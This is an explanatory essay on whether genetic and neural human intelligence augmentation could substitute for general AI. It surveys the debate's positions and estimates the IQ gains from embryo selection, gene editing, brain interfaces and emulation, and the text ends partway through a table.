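# Intelligence augmentation as an alternative to general AI: could enhanced humans cure ageing, end scarcity and settle space?

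## The proposal and the positions people take on it

Intelligence augmentation means raising people's general problem-solving ability by biological or technical means. Candidate methods include selecting embryos by their genes, editing genes, and connecting brains to electronics. Some people now propose that augmentation could substitute for general AI, an artificial system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work and can act on its own. On this view, much cleverer people could end ageing, make material goods plentiful and settle space without general AI.

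In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA), his name for augmentation, could provide what people hope to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI): abundant energy and fast transport, breakthroughs in physics and biology, cures, longer and healthier lives, cheap housing and food, films and software. (X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Human ingenuity already produces such things, he reasons, and more ingenuity would produce more of them. "In general, human intelligence can replace hypothetical AGI," he writes. With millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing, nobody would need to gamble on AGI. He thinks that gamble is terrible because he expects AGI built on present understanding to kill everyone. He does not mention settling space, but the same reasoning would apply.

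Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on AI alignment, the problem of building an AI whose aims are good for people, before he turned to augmentation. In March 2026 he argued for augmentation on the Effective Altruism Forum in *New cause area*. When a commenter there objected that it would come too late to help with AI, he answered that it is also useful for showing that people have no need to "risk everything on AGI". He also says there that he is not a trained biologist and that his technical articles have not been peer reviewed. The claim that augmentation could replace general AI is an argument from analogy. *HIA and X-risk part 1* contains no estimate of how many very able people it would take to end ageing, or how long they would need.

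Benson-Tilsen supports the general direction with the reversal test, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on enhancement. The test asks people who doubt that raising human intelligence would lower existential risk whether lowering intelligence would do so. Almost nobody thinks it would, so the doubters must believe that the present level happens to be about the best one, which would be quite a coincidence. Benson-Tilsen concedes that this is no proof. It challenges people who prefer things as they are, but at most it supports *some* increase, and it doesn't settle whether a large increase would bring the benefits on his list.

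### IQ, standard deviations and two kinds of AI

An IQ test combines tasks such as vocabulary, number series and spatial puzzles, and compares a person's total score with those of a sample of people the same age. People who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at the others, so a single score is informative. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115.

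High scores thin out very fast. If intelligence followed the bell curve exactly, all the way out, the numbers would be these:

| SDs above the mean | IQ | How rare | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

The last row is the target Benson-Tilsen set in October 2024. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he called for "many people who are 7 SDs above the mean", a level he rounds to one person in 10^12. More than 100 billion people have ever lived, so by this estimate probably none of them reached it. He stops at 7 SDs because changing the process that creates humans carries risks, and going further would add to them unnecessarily.

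A figure like "IQ 205", which is 7 SDs above the mean, is an extrapolation. Test makers calibrate their tests on samples of a few thousand people, which contain nobody at even 5 SDs, and no one has observed what a person at 7 SDs could do. The figure expresses how rare such a person would be if the curve held. Because IQ is basically a ranking, the step from 5 to 7 SDs need not add the same amount of ability as the step from 1 to 3.

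Benson-Tilsen also uses "strong" amplification in two senses. In the *Overview* it means a level, 7 SDs above average (an IQ of 205), while in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, from January 2026, it means an increase of 30 or 50 IQ points. A 50-point increase would give an average person an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 already has. The same increase would reach 205 only for someone who started at 155. Here "strong augmentation" refers to the level, meaning people well beyond the most able humans now alive.

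IQ is also narrower than what everyone in this debate cares about. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the limiting factor. He includes creativity, judgement, philosophical ability, memory and the ability to contribute to a team, but leaves out kindness, determination, conscientiousness and emotional regulation. In practice, he says, intelligence has to mean IQ, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. He admits that IQ is "far from capturing everything" but defends it as a good enough stand-in. It may be good enough for finding relevant genes, but that is less clear for producing scientists, who need some of the traits he leaves out, especially determination.

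Narrow AI is software built for a bounded task, such as predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence. People on the augmented path could still use it. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to shut down frontier AI development, allow in If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up augmentation. The proposal is therefore an alternative between general AI and augmented people who use narrow AI. Measuring what augmentation contributes, however, requires comparing augmented people with ordinary people who have the same software. Today's large language models fit the division between narrow and general AI badly, since a single model writes programs, works on mathematics and drafts letters. Augmented people would have more help if such models counted as narrow than if they counted as general.

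### From a route to superintelligence to a substitute for it

Intelligence augmentation is an older idea than the present argument, but its purpose has changed. Neither Vernor Vinge nor Nick Bostrom offered it as a way of doing without intelligent machines. *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), by Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise, including a close union of people with computers and the biological improvement of the human intellect. He expected it within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was improving so steadily. He thought competition made it unavoidable but that people could still influence how it began, and he discussed intelligence amplification in that context. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered the biological route in more detail. (A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the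 best humans in practically every field.) According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, for instance through many rounds of embryo selection within one generation. But Bostrom treated this as a preliminary step, writing in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that the most attractive path to *machine* superintelligence might be to enhance human cognition first.

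### Four positions

People who take augmentation seriously now disagree about whether general AI should come at all, and if so, who should build it and when.

In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Kaarel Hänni argues that humanity should raise the capabilities of humans instead of creating AIs smarter than humans "for at least the next 100 years". He includes improvement through education and culture as well as biology, and finds it plausible that improving oneself will always be better than designing a new kind of mind. His main reason is that somewhat modified humans would probably keep roughly human values. Hänni wrote the note to counter Beren Millidge's view that a future of biological enhancement is more frightening than one of AI. He acknowledges that the note lists only advantages of the human path and does not weigh them against those of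 the AI path, and that both paths may be bad.

Yudkowsky and Soares want augmented humans first and superintelligence afterwards. They think alignment is solvable in principle but far out of reach in practice, partly because today's researchers cannot tell a real solution from an idea that only feels like one. People one or two steps above Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting an idea to work when it won't. Given years or decades, many such people could then design a safe superintelligence. This is a smaller job than the one Benson-Tilsen describes, because augmented people would have to solve a single research problem and would not have to end ageing. If Anyone Builds It presents the plan as one of several options and as very uncertain. The plan also depends on a halt to AI development, because augmented people could not win a race against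 AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T.

Others would put AI first. A commenter under *New cause area* suggested that the top priority should remain a safe, aligned AI, which could then develop augmentation faster and more safely than people could alone. The commenter called augmentation a "secondary strategy", worth some money as a hedge. This plan depends on present-day humans building an aligned AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they cannot do. If it succeeded, augmentation would no longer be needed for cures or abundance, because the AI could presumably supply those too, though people might still want to be cleverer for its own sake.

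One can also reject general AI without calling for cleverer people. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the gates" to general AI and superintelligence. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that humanity can do this without giving up the technology's promise, and should build many other forms of AI, create institutions to manage them, and keep AI as a human tool. If ordinary people with good tools can get most of what general AI offers, augmentation is still welcome but less urgent as a replacement. Solar power, reusable rockets and conventional research on ageing are all advancing without augmented people. This approach may be too slow, though, since unaugmented people have already worked on some of these problems for generations.

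Benson-Tilsen moves between these camps. In 2024 his aim was to create people who could "navigate the creation of AGI", which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. By March 2026 he had become pessimistic about alignment, and he was unsure whether augmented people would help most by solving it or by finding some other way to make the world safe. So even if augmented humans would make good alignment researchers, it does not follow that they could do without AI.

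### The chain of steps

For augmentation to replace general AI, all of the following must hold.

1. Some method adds a great deal of intelligence, safely, to a large number of people.
2. The gain appears as research ability and not only as higher test scores.
3. More able researchers speed up research as a whole.
4. Faster research actually reaches the goals: an end to ageing, material abundance, the settlement of space.
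5. The results arrive within a period that people are willing to wait.
6. Nobody builds general AI in the meantime.
7. The augmented people put their ability to good use and do not become a danger themselves.

The people named above already dispute several of these. Whether able researchers speed up research depends on what is holding it back. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is mostly a shortage of ideas, since no one knows how to cure cancer and finding out takes brainpower. One of his critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the world may lack the capacity to carry out the ideas it already has, in which case raising average intelligence would matter more than adding a few thousand geniuses. Benson-Tilsen answered that ideas and the capacity to carry them out are probably both in short supply. If he is right, greater intelligence would still help, but by less than the size of the increase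 suggests, because clinical trials and construction would not go faster just because a cleverer person planned them.

Even some sympathetic readers are troubled by the need to hold AI back. In the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a defender of genetic enhancement argued that the existing human gene pool contains enough variation to go far beyond the smartest people in history, without an "uncontrollable computer god". One commenter accepted the biology but doubted there would be enough time. The commenter could barely see a route to a ban on general AI, and could see none to a ban strict enough to stop reckless actors for ten or twenty years. Augmented people might also make matters worse by working on general AI. Benson-Tilsen lists this among his own worries in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, because very able people tend to like technical, ambitious puzzles,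 and research on general AI is full of them.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its seven steps. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all seven would hold about one time in five. This figure is only an illustration, because the steps are not independent (a long ban on AI would relax the deadline, for example) and most of them can hold in part, so augmentation might bring abundance sooner and still fail to end ageing. General AI also depends on a series of steps, including alignment, so a low probability for one route does not show which is more likely to succeed until someone has estimated the other.

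The four positions also depend on different steps. Hänni's long postponement requires AI to be held back for a century and augmented people to stay humane, but it doesn't require fast progress on ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares's position doesn't depend on abundance. Aguirre's doesn't depend on augmentation, though it requires a lasting limit on AI as much as theirs does. Only the full replacement claim requires every step, and it is especially sensitive to the size of the first, the gain in intelligence. A gain of a few IQ points would do very little to advance the later steps.

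## How much intelligence could be added

Parents can already buy one form of augmentation, embryo selection. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a company reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents use the resulting genetic scores to help choose which embryo to implant. Companies in this business include Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026). The likely gain in intelligence is a few IQ points.

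### What a polygenic score predicts

Thousands of genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs) affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists find them by giving cognitive tests to hundreds of thousands of people and checking separately whether each variant is more common among those who do well. A polygenic score adds up the variants that a person or an embryo carries, each weighted by the strength of its association with the trait. The usual measure of the score's accuracy is R², the share of the variance in the trait that it predicts. The square root of R² is the correlation between the score and the trait, so a score with an R² of 12 per cent for IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with it.

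Early scores for intelligence had an R² below 1 per cent, according to Oxley (2024), and two large studies in 2018 raised it to 4.4–4.8 per cent. Benson-Tilsen's calculations in the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* start from a public score with an R² a little above 12 per cent.

Larger studies will improve the scores, but only up to a limit. Most studies read common variants, so the limit is the share of variance that all common variants together account for. Geneticists can estimate that share without first building a perfect score. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts it at about 19 per cent for IQ. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* gives a figure above 33 per cent, or above 44 per cent with better intelligence tests. Rare variants probably matter too, but they are hard to use. Gusev describes an analysis of some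 450,000 people in which a score built from rare mutations predicted only 0.17 per cent of the variance in IQ.

### The best of ten embryos

The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is the product of two numbers. One is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SDs, written here as E(*n*). For ten draws it is 1.54. The other is how much the score varies among embryos of the same couple. These embryos are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variance in a population lies between siblings. The other half lies between families, where a couple choosing among its own embryos cannot use it. In IQ points, then:

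gain = E(*n*) × √(R²/2) × 15

With an R² of 12 per cent and ten embryos, this comes to 1.54 × √(0.12/2) × 15, or about 5.7 points. More embryos help less and less:

| Embryos | E(*n*) | Gain in IQ points at an R² of 12 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 17.9 |

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev calls even ten healthy embryos optimistic for a real IVF patient. Some embryos also fail to implant, so parents may end up with their second or third choice.

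### Scores work less well between siblings

The 5.7 points are a maximum, because the formula treats the whole score as a cause of intelligence, when part of it reflects family circumstances. Parents who carry variants associated with long schooling tend to have more education and money, and their children tend to inherit the variants and also grow up in a better-off home. A score can therefore predict a stranger's IQ partly because it is correlated with family background. This part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between two embryos, because they would grow up in the same home.

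Comparing siblings removes this problem. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities, and educational traits* (Lin, Plomin and colleagues, 2025) compared non-identical twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. Among unrelated adults, a score one SD higher was associated with general cognitive ability 0.30 SD higher, or 4.5 IQ points. Between twins, the difference was only 0.15 SD. For adult height the two figures were 0.61 and 0.53, so comparing twins does not always shrink the association this much. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated with cognitive performance* reports a similar pattern among children aged nine and ten, with most of the association between scores and cognition coming from differences between families.

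If the 12 per cent score loses half its effect in the same way, the gain from ten embryos falls from 5.7 points to about 2.9. The older score that Lin and Plomin's team used would give about 2.4. That estimate rests on only about a thousand twin pairs, so its margin of error runs from about 1 point to nearly 4.

Better data could raise the gain. In *Science fictions*, Gusev uses a large sibling study by Howe and colleagues to estimate that a perfect genetic score made from common variants would predict at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ through the direct effects of the child's own genes. Selecting from ten embryos would then add about 6 points. He compares this with the typical difference of 8 points when one person takes two tests a month apart. The parents of one child would therefore notice little, but across many children the measurement errors would average out and a real gain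 of 6 points would remain.

### The newest company claim

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it says can optimise embryos "for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents would not otherwise choose the lowest-scoring embryo on purpose, so an average embryo is a better comparison. Against that baseline, the company's own whitepaper gives a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos and about 5 from five. Karavani and colleagues (*Cell*, 2019) had estimated about 3 points from ten and about 2.5 from five.

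Nucleus also claims that its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in underlying ability between siblings. Putting 19 per cent into the formula above gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the company's sums are consistent, but the 19 per cent itself is doubtful. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using a brief test of verbal and numerical reasoning. It then adjusted its figure upwards because people's results on a brief test vary from day to day. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because parents care about a child's ability rather than one test result, but it could be large. If the test had a reliability of 0.6, for instance, the score would predict only about 11 per cent of the variance in the actual results, before adjustment. Gusev's limit of 14 per cent applies to unadjusted results, so Nucleus has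 not necessarily exceeded it.

A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* called the predictions extremely uncertain and put the modelled benefit at "perhaps a few IQ points". Nucleus only began scoring embryos in 2025, so no child whose parents used its scores is old enough to take a proper IQ test.

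The watchdog has a point even if the company's numbers are right. The IQs of two siblings often differ by 15 points or more, mostly for reasons that no score can predict. A child chosen with an average advantage of 7 points would outscore a randomly chosen sibling about 68 per cent of the time. With an advantage of 2.9 points, the figure is about 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

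The gain is smaller still for most of the world's people, because researchers have trained the scores mainly on Europeans. The scores often rely on variants that don't affect intelligence themselves but tend to be inherited with nearby ones that do. In other populations, the two may not be inherited together. Gusev reports a test in which a genetic score for IQ predicted 2.6 per cent of the variance in British people but only 0.5 or 0.6 per cent in people from Poland, China and Nigeria. The gain depends on the square root of this share (R²), so a drop of that size would cut it by more than half.

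Small gains still matter across a population. Martschenko and Trejo recount that Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has imagined a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. If a whole population gained 5 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would also nearly triple, from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 260. That would be a large social change but would not produce strong augmentation. Even if all 8 billion people alive gained 5 points, the expected number at least 7 SDs above today's mean would rise only from 0.01 to 0.1.

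### Selecting again and again

A much larger gain requires either many rounds of selection or finer selection. In vitro gametogenesis (IVG), which means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells, such as skin cells, would allow many rounds. Researchers have bred healthy mice this way, but nobody has used IVG to make human eggs or sperm that a clinic could safely use.

Companies want IVG partly for the extra embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* explains that each IVF cycle yields only a few, which limits what selection can do, and that Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly therefore regards IVG as a priority. But going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, as the table above shows. The greater attraction is that a laboratory could breed several generations without anyone being born in between:

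1. Technicians make embryos from the chosen parents and score them.
2. They take stem cells from the best embryos.
3. They turn those stem cells into eggs and sperm by IVG.
4. They combine eggs and sperm from different lines and score the new embryos.
5. After enough rounds, a woman carries the best embryo to term.

Selecting the best of ten each time, it would take about 19 rounds to add 7 SDs, or 105 points, at 5.7 points a round, and about 37 rounds at 2.9 points. The real numbers would be higher. Selection uses up the variation it works on, so later rounds gain less unless the laboratory starts with many unrelated founders. The score also becomes less accurate, because each generation reshuffles the DNA and separates the variants in the score from the nearby variants that affect the brain. Researchers would have to rebuild the score along the way, with no adults from the new lines to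 test.

### Choosing chromosomes

Chromosome selection would raise scores more in a single step than embryo selection. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a child receives one of each pair from each parent. The embryo with the best total score may still carry the worse version of many chromosomes. Chromosome selection would instead take the better of the mother's two copies and the better of the father's two for every pair. If all the chromosomes were the same size, the child's score would be about 3.8 SDs above the average for that couple's children, compared with about 1.1 SDs for the best of ten embryos.

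For the 12 per cent score, a gain of 3.8 SDs would mean about 20 IQ points, or about 10 if the effect is half as large between siblings. These figures are slightly too high because chromosomes differ in size. More donors would increase the gain: with ten copies to choose from at each of the 46 places, the score would rise by about 10 SDs, though the child would have many genetic parents.

Benson-Tilsen also describes iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number to make eggs and sperm. If technicians could make cells go through meiosis in a dish and keep growing afterwards, they could choose the best results and repeat the process without making embryos at each stage. He estimates very roughly that this could move a score by more than 10 SDs in a few months for about $100,000. The laboratory technique this requires does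 not yet exist, so his figure is a poor guide to the cost of a first attempt.

### Editing many variants at once

Multiplex editing means changing many places in a genome. Its great advantage over selection is that it isn't limited to variants the parents carry. In a 2025 analysis in *Nature*, Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and other illnesses. They described such editing as speculative.

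Their result for diseases does not carry over directly to intelligence. A disease often has something like a threshold, and many patients are only just past it, so a small reduction in risk can prevent many cases. Gusev makes this point about embryo selection, and it holds for editing as well. IQ has no such threshold, and each variant adds only a fraction of a point. If each successful edit added 0.3 points, a gain of 105 points would take 350 successful edits.

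Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. Parents who choose an embryo choose long stretches of DNA, so it doesn't matter whether the score is based on the variant that affects the brain or only on its neighbour, because the child gets both. An edit changes a single place, so it does nothing useful if that place is only a neighbour. Gusev notes that each association typically marks a region with many correlated variants, of which one or two matter, and that researchers have confirmed very few of these by experiment. If geneticists picked the right variant one time in three, they would have to make about 1,050 edits to get those 350 useful ones.

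No one has made nearly that many edits in a human embryo that became a child. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, whose work on gene-edited babies became public in 2018, targeted one gene. Technicians could instead edit stem cells, check the results, discard the failures and make an embryo from the rest, but this would require turning the cells into healthy eggs or sperm, which is still an unsolved problem.

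### Benson-Tilsen's 50 points against his own target

In the *Overview*, Benson-Tilsen argues that scientists already know well enough what genome would produce a genius. He calculates that a polygenic score with an R² above 12 per cent correlates with IQ at more than 1/3, so raising the score by 10 SDs should raise IQ by more than 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points.

But his target is 7 SDs, which is 105 points. To get there with 10 SDs of selection, the correlation would have to be 0.7, and the score would have to explain 49 per cent of the variance. That is about as much as all genetic differences together explain in the twin studies that Lin, Plomin and colleagues cite. Benson-Tilsen himself puts the genetic share above 70 per cent, which would leave more room, but even then a 49 per cent score would need most of the genetic information there is to find. The alternative is to select harder:

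| Score | Correlation with IQ | Gain from 10 SDs of selection | SDs of selection needed for 105 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public score, measured between twins | 0.15 | 23 points | 47 |
| Benson-Tilsen's assumption | 0.33 | 50 points | 21 |
| Gusev's limit for common variants | 0.37 | 56 points | 19 |
| Nucleus's claim | 0.44 | 65 points | 16 |
| Score that explains 49 per cent | 0.70 | 105 points | 10 |

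So his calculation supports about half of his target, or less than a quarter with the twin result for the older score. Starting with very able parents would close some of the gap, though their children tend to fall partway back towards the average. A gain of 50 points would still be extraordinary and could take some children of gifted parents beyond anyone now alive. The shortfall matters mainly to people who think only the full 7 SDs would be enough.

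### Why a straight line may not hold

All the rows in that table are based on the assumption that the tenth SD of selection adds as much intelligence as the first. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²³ would score at least 10 SDs above the mean. No study has included such a person, so nobody has tested the assumption that far above the mean.

Genes might interact, so a variant that helps in an ordinary brain might do nothing, or do harm, in a brain that already carries thousands of others like it. There is little sign of this within the normal range. Lin, Plomin and colleagues checked whether effects on cognitive and educational traits were weaker or stronger at very high or low scores, and found no such pattern. Animal breeding offers some encouragement beyond the normal range. Chicken breeders have pushed growth far beyond anything in their original flocks, and simple sums of small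 genetic effects worked well for a long time. However, the same birds are prone to leg and heart problems, which suggests that selecting hard for one trait is risky.

Such side effects arise because most variants affect more than one trait. Genetic studies have found overlap between variants associated with higher cognitive scores and those associated with autism and anorexia. The overlap does little harm in ordinary people, and people with high IQs are on average somewhat healthier than others. But this may not hold for a genome with nearly all of the variants for higher scores. Technicians would surely select for health at the same time, but each additional aim leaves less selection for intelligence.

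Strong selection would also magnify errors in the score itself. Gusev discusses a result by Young and colleagues, who separated the effects of variants in a child from the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. For cognitive ability the two had a correlation of −0.59, so variants that appeared helpful by one measure often appeared harmful by the other. Young's team suspected that volunteer bias in the UK Biobank had distorted the figure, but their simulation of strong bias produced a correlation of only −0.26. Gusev concludes that geneticists do not yet understand what these scores contain, not that the variants really have opposite effects. When parents choose among ten embryos, such errors reduce the gain by a point or two. Over 10 SDs of selection, they could waste much of the effort or push development in a direction that nobody intended.

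Editing also causes damage, because the tools sometimes cut in the wrong place or delete DNA near the right one. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of doing no harm, a cell would survive 350 edits unharmed only about 3 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per edit, the chance would be about 70 per cent. Technicians could sequence the cells and keep the undamaged ones, but growing cells repeatedly in a dish also causes new mutations.

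Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is instead getting the epigenetic marks right. These are chemical tags that help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need particular patterns of them for an embryo to develop normally. Natural eggs and sperm acquire these patterns as they form, but a laboratory-made cell can have an excellent DNA sequence and the wrong marks, which a polygenic score would not detect. He says scientists don't fully understand which patterns are right or how to produce them. One possible workaround is to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, which already carry the correct marks, but this would limit how much a laboratory could change.

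### Why evolution has not already done it

A more general reason for doubt is that if greater intelligence is so useful, and a modest change to the brain would provide it, natural selection should have made that change long ago. People call this argument Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially increased intelligence does not last. Benson-Tilsen accepts it as a constraint. He reasons that any change that raises intelligence must either have been out of evolution's reach or have brought some disadvantage for survival and reproduction.

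He also lists several ways round it. Evolution is slow to remove mildly harmful mutations, and new ones keep arriving, so everyone carries many. Laboratory selection could be far stronger. Some old disadvantages no longer matter much, such as a brain that burns more energy, which was dangerous when food was scarce. Parents may also value intelligence for its own sake, even if it would once have meant fewer descendants. And enhancement could use metal, wires and radio, which were never available to evolution.

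The argument therefore applies much more strongly to pills than to selection on thousands of genetic variants. A single mutation could easily have raised or lowered the level of a brain chemical, so it would be surprising if a drug that did the same made healthy people much cleverer without some drawback. Each of the thousands of variants, by contrast, has so small an effect that evolution could hardly act on it. People still differ so much in their genes for intelligence that evolution has clearly not settled on one best genome. But some variants that lower intelligence may survive because they do good elsewhere in the body, and nobody knows how many.

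### Routes for people already alive

Every genetic method described so far works on future children, who need to grow up before they can do research. A method that worked on adults would be much faster, but there is less scope to enhance them.

Benson-Tilsen dismisses most of the familiar options, including supplements, brain training, computer aids and better sleep. Some of them restore what a person has lost through tiredness, illness or distraction, and he thinks magnetic brain stimulation might do the same, but none would raise the limit of what a healthy, rested person can understand. He thinks removing lead from the environment is well worth doing but would not greatly raise humanity's maximum intelligence either. He is more curious about signalling molecules that might return parts of an adult brain to a childlike state of rapid learning, though he admits he has not studied the idea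 enough to know whether it makes sense. Adult brains may also have lost connections since childhood that no drug can restore.

Gene therapy would try to put favourable variants into the brain cells of adults. The main obstacle is delivery, because an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and a treatment would have to reach a large share of them safely, whereas an edited embryo starts as one cell. Many of the relevant genes also act while the brain is growing and are no longer active in adults. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the method is 2 to 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 points, though this is his own judgement and no trial has tested it. If he is right, gene therapy could give some of today's best scientists a level of intelligence that has rarely existed, without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

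Brain-computer interfaces record the activity of neurons through electrodes, and some can also stimulate them. They have helped paralysed people control computers, but making a healthy person better at hard problems is a different task. A basic difficulty, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that nobody knows what the computer should compute. A machine can already supply facts and arithmetic through a screen. To improve thinking from inside the brain, programmers would have to write code that did something useful with raw neural signals.

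His preferred version avoids that difficulty by leaving the computer out. Electrodes would carry signals from one part of the brain to another, and the neurons would learn to use this extra wiring. One reason to think wiring matters is that white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, takes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Present implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, however, and he thinks a major effect would probably need more than a million. Even that is far fewer than the some 200 million fibres in the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so adding more of them would do serious damage.

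Brain-to-brain interfaces might need about a hundred times fewer connections, close to what engineers can already build. Two people might share half-formed ideas faster than they could put them into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is worth trying, but he is unsure that it would make anyone much better at difficult problems. The linked people would still be two people, and research teams already share ideas by talking. He also mentions connecting a brain to living tissue in a vat, or transplanting more than 100 million new neurons into it. Adding 100 million would increase the brain's total by only about 0.1 per cent, and surgeons could not be sure that the new neurons would work with the existing ones.

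None of these adult methods has even the weak evidence that supports embryo selection. Polygenic scores have a measured correlation with intelligence, whereas researchers would first have to find out whether wiring, drugs or transplants increase general ability at all. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that his comparison of methods is uncertain, and labels the figures in his summary table as made up.

### Brain emulation

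Brain emulation is partly augmentation and partly AI. Scientists would scan a human brain in great detail, work out how its neurons behave, and simulate it on a computer. A good enough simulation would think as the scanned person did, with the same memories and, one hopes, the same values. In that sense it would be a human mind on new hardware, and its owners could make it faster or try out improvements.

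But an emulation would also be software. Its owners could copy it thousands of times, pause it, alter it and run it on ever larger computers, without the size limit a skull puts on a brain. A good enough emulation would therefore count as general AI. Anyone who counts emulation as augmentation can easily argue that augmented humans could do whatever general AI could, because their definition of augmentation already includes general AI.

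Benson-Tilsen is wary of brain emulation, mainly on safety grounds. A partial success might teach engineers how to build general AI without giving them a faithful copy of anyone. Errors could also change what the emulated person cares about, especially because the older, deeper parts of the brain that carry much of human motivation vary more in structure and are harder to model. The science is also a long way off. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about what neurons do in less than a second, but little about the processes lasting more than five seconds that he considers necessary for serious thought.

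### The routes compared

One customer told CBS News (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*) that she had paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos for health reasons. The other strong routes have no customers yet. The table's gains for genetic methods are averages and assume that the effects of variants simply add up.

| Route | Plausible gain | Evidence | Present stage |
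|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | About 2 to 3 points with public scores; Nucleus claims 7 | Comparisons of siblings, but no IQ results from selected children | On sale |
| Repeated selection with IVG | Perhaps tens of points; 105 would take at least 19 to 37 rounds | Arithmetic and animal breeding | IVG works in mice, but not yet reliably in humans |
| Chromosome selection | About 10 to 20 points with two parents, more with many donors | Arithmetic and Benson-Tilsen's simulations | Unproven in humans |
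| Multiplex editing of embryos or stem cells | Possibly very large, if researchers can identify the right variants | Models of disease risk | Far from hundreds of safe edits |
| Drugs, training and stimulation | Small for healthy adults, and often only a return to normal | Little sign of a large general gain | Many products in use |
| Gene therapy for adult brains | At most 30 to 45 points on an optimistic guess | Benson-Tilsen's judgement | No good way to reach enough cells |
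| Brain-computer and brain-to-brain interfaces | Unknown | Medical implants, which do not test for higher intelligence | Fewer than 10,000 connections, against perhaps a million needed for extra wiring |
| Brain emulation | Potentially unlimited, but it would also be general AI | No working human example | Basic science still missing |

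## What higher ability does to a person's research output

Suppose one of the stronger methods works, and a child who would have had an IQ of 120 grows up with an IQ of 170. The second step in the chain holds only if she makes more or better discoveries than she would have at 120. Nobody has raised a person's intelligence by that much, so the evidence comes from people who are naturally very able. Psychologists and economists have followed several thousand of them from their teens into adulthood.

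### Differences within the top 1 per cent

Extra intelligence apparently still matters above an IQ of about 120, according to Stewart-Williams in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. The opposite view, known as the threshold hypothesis, would make strong augmentation pointless if it were true, but Stewart-Williams calls it well loved and apparently false.

The main evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), a long-running American project. To find gifted children, its researchers gave the SAT, a college entrance exam, to children aged 13 or younger. The exam is meant for people about four years older, so it can separate very able 13-year-olds who would all get top marks on a test for their own age.

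*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a comparison of more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1 per cent of ability. The researchers grouped them into quarters by combined mathematical and verbal score and looked at their careers more than 25 years later. The odds ratios below compare the top quarter with the bottom quarter, as quoted in *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, an article by RIOT IQ, which sells IQ tests.

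| Outcome | Share of the general population | Odds ratio, top quarter against bottom quarter |
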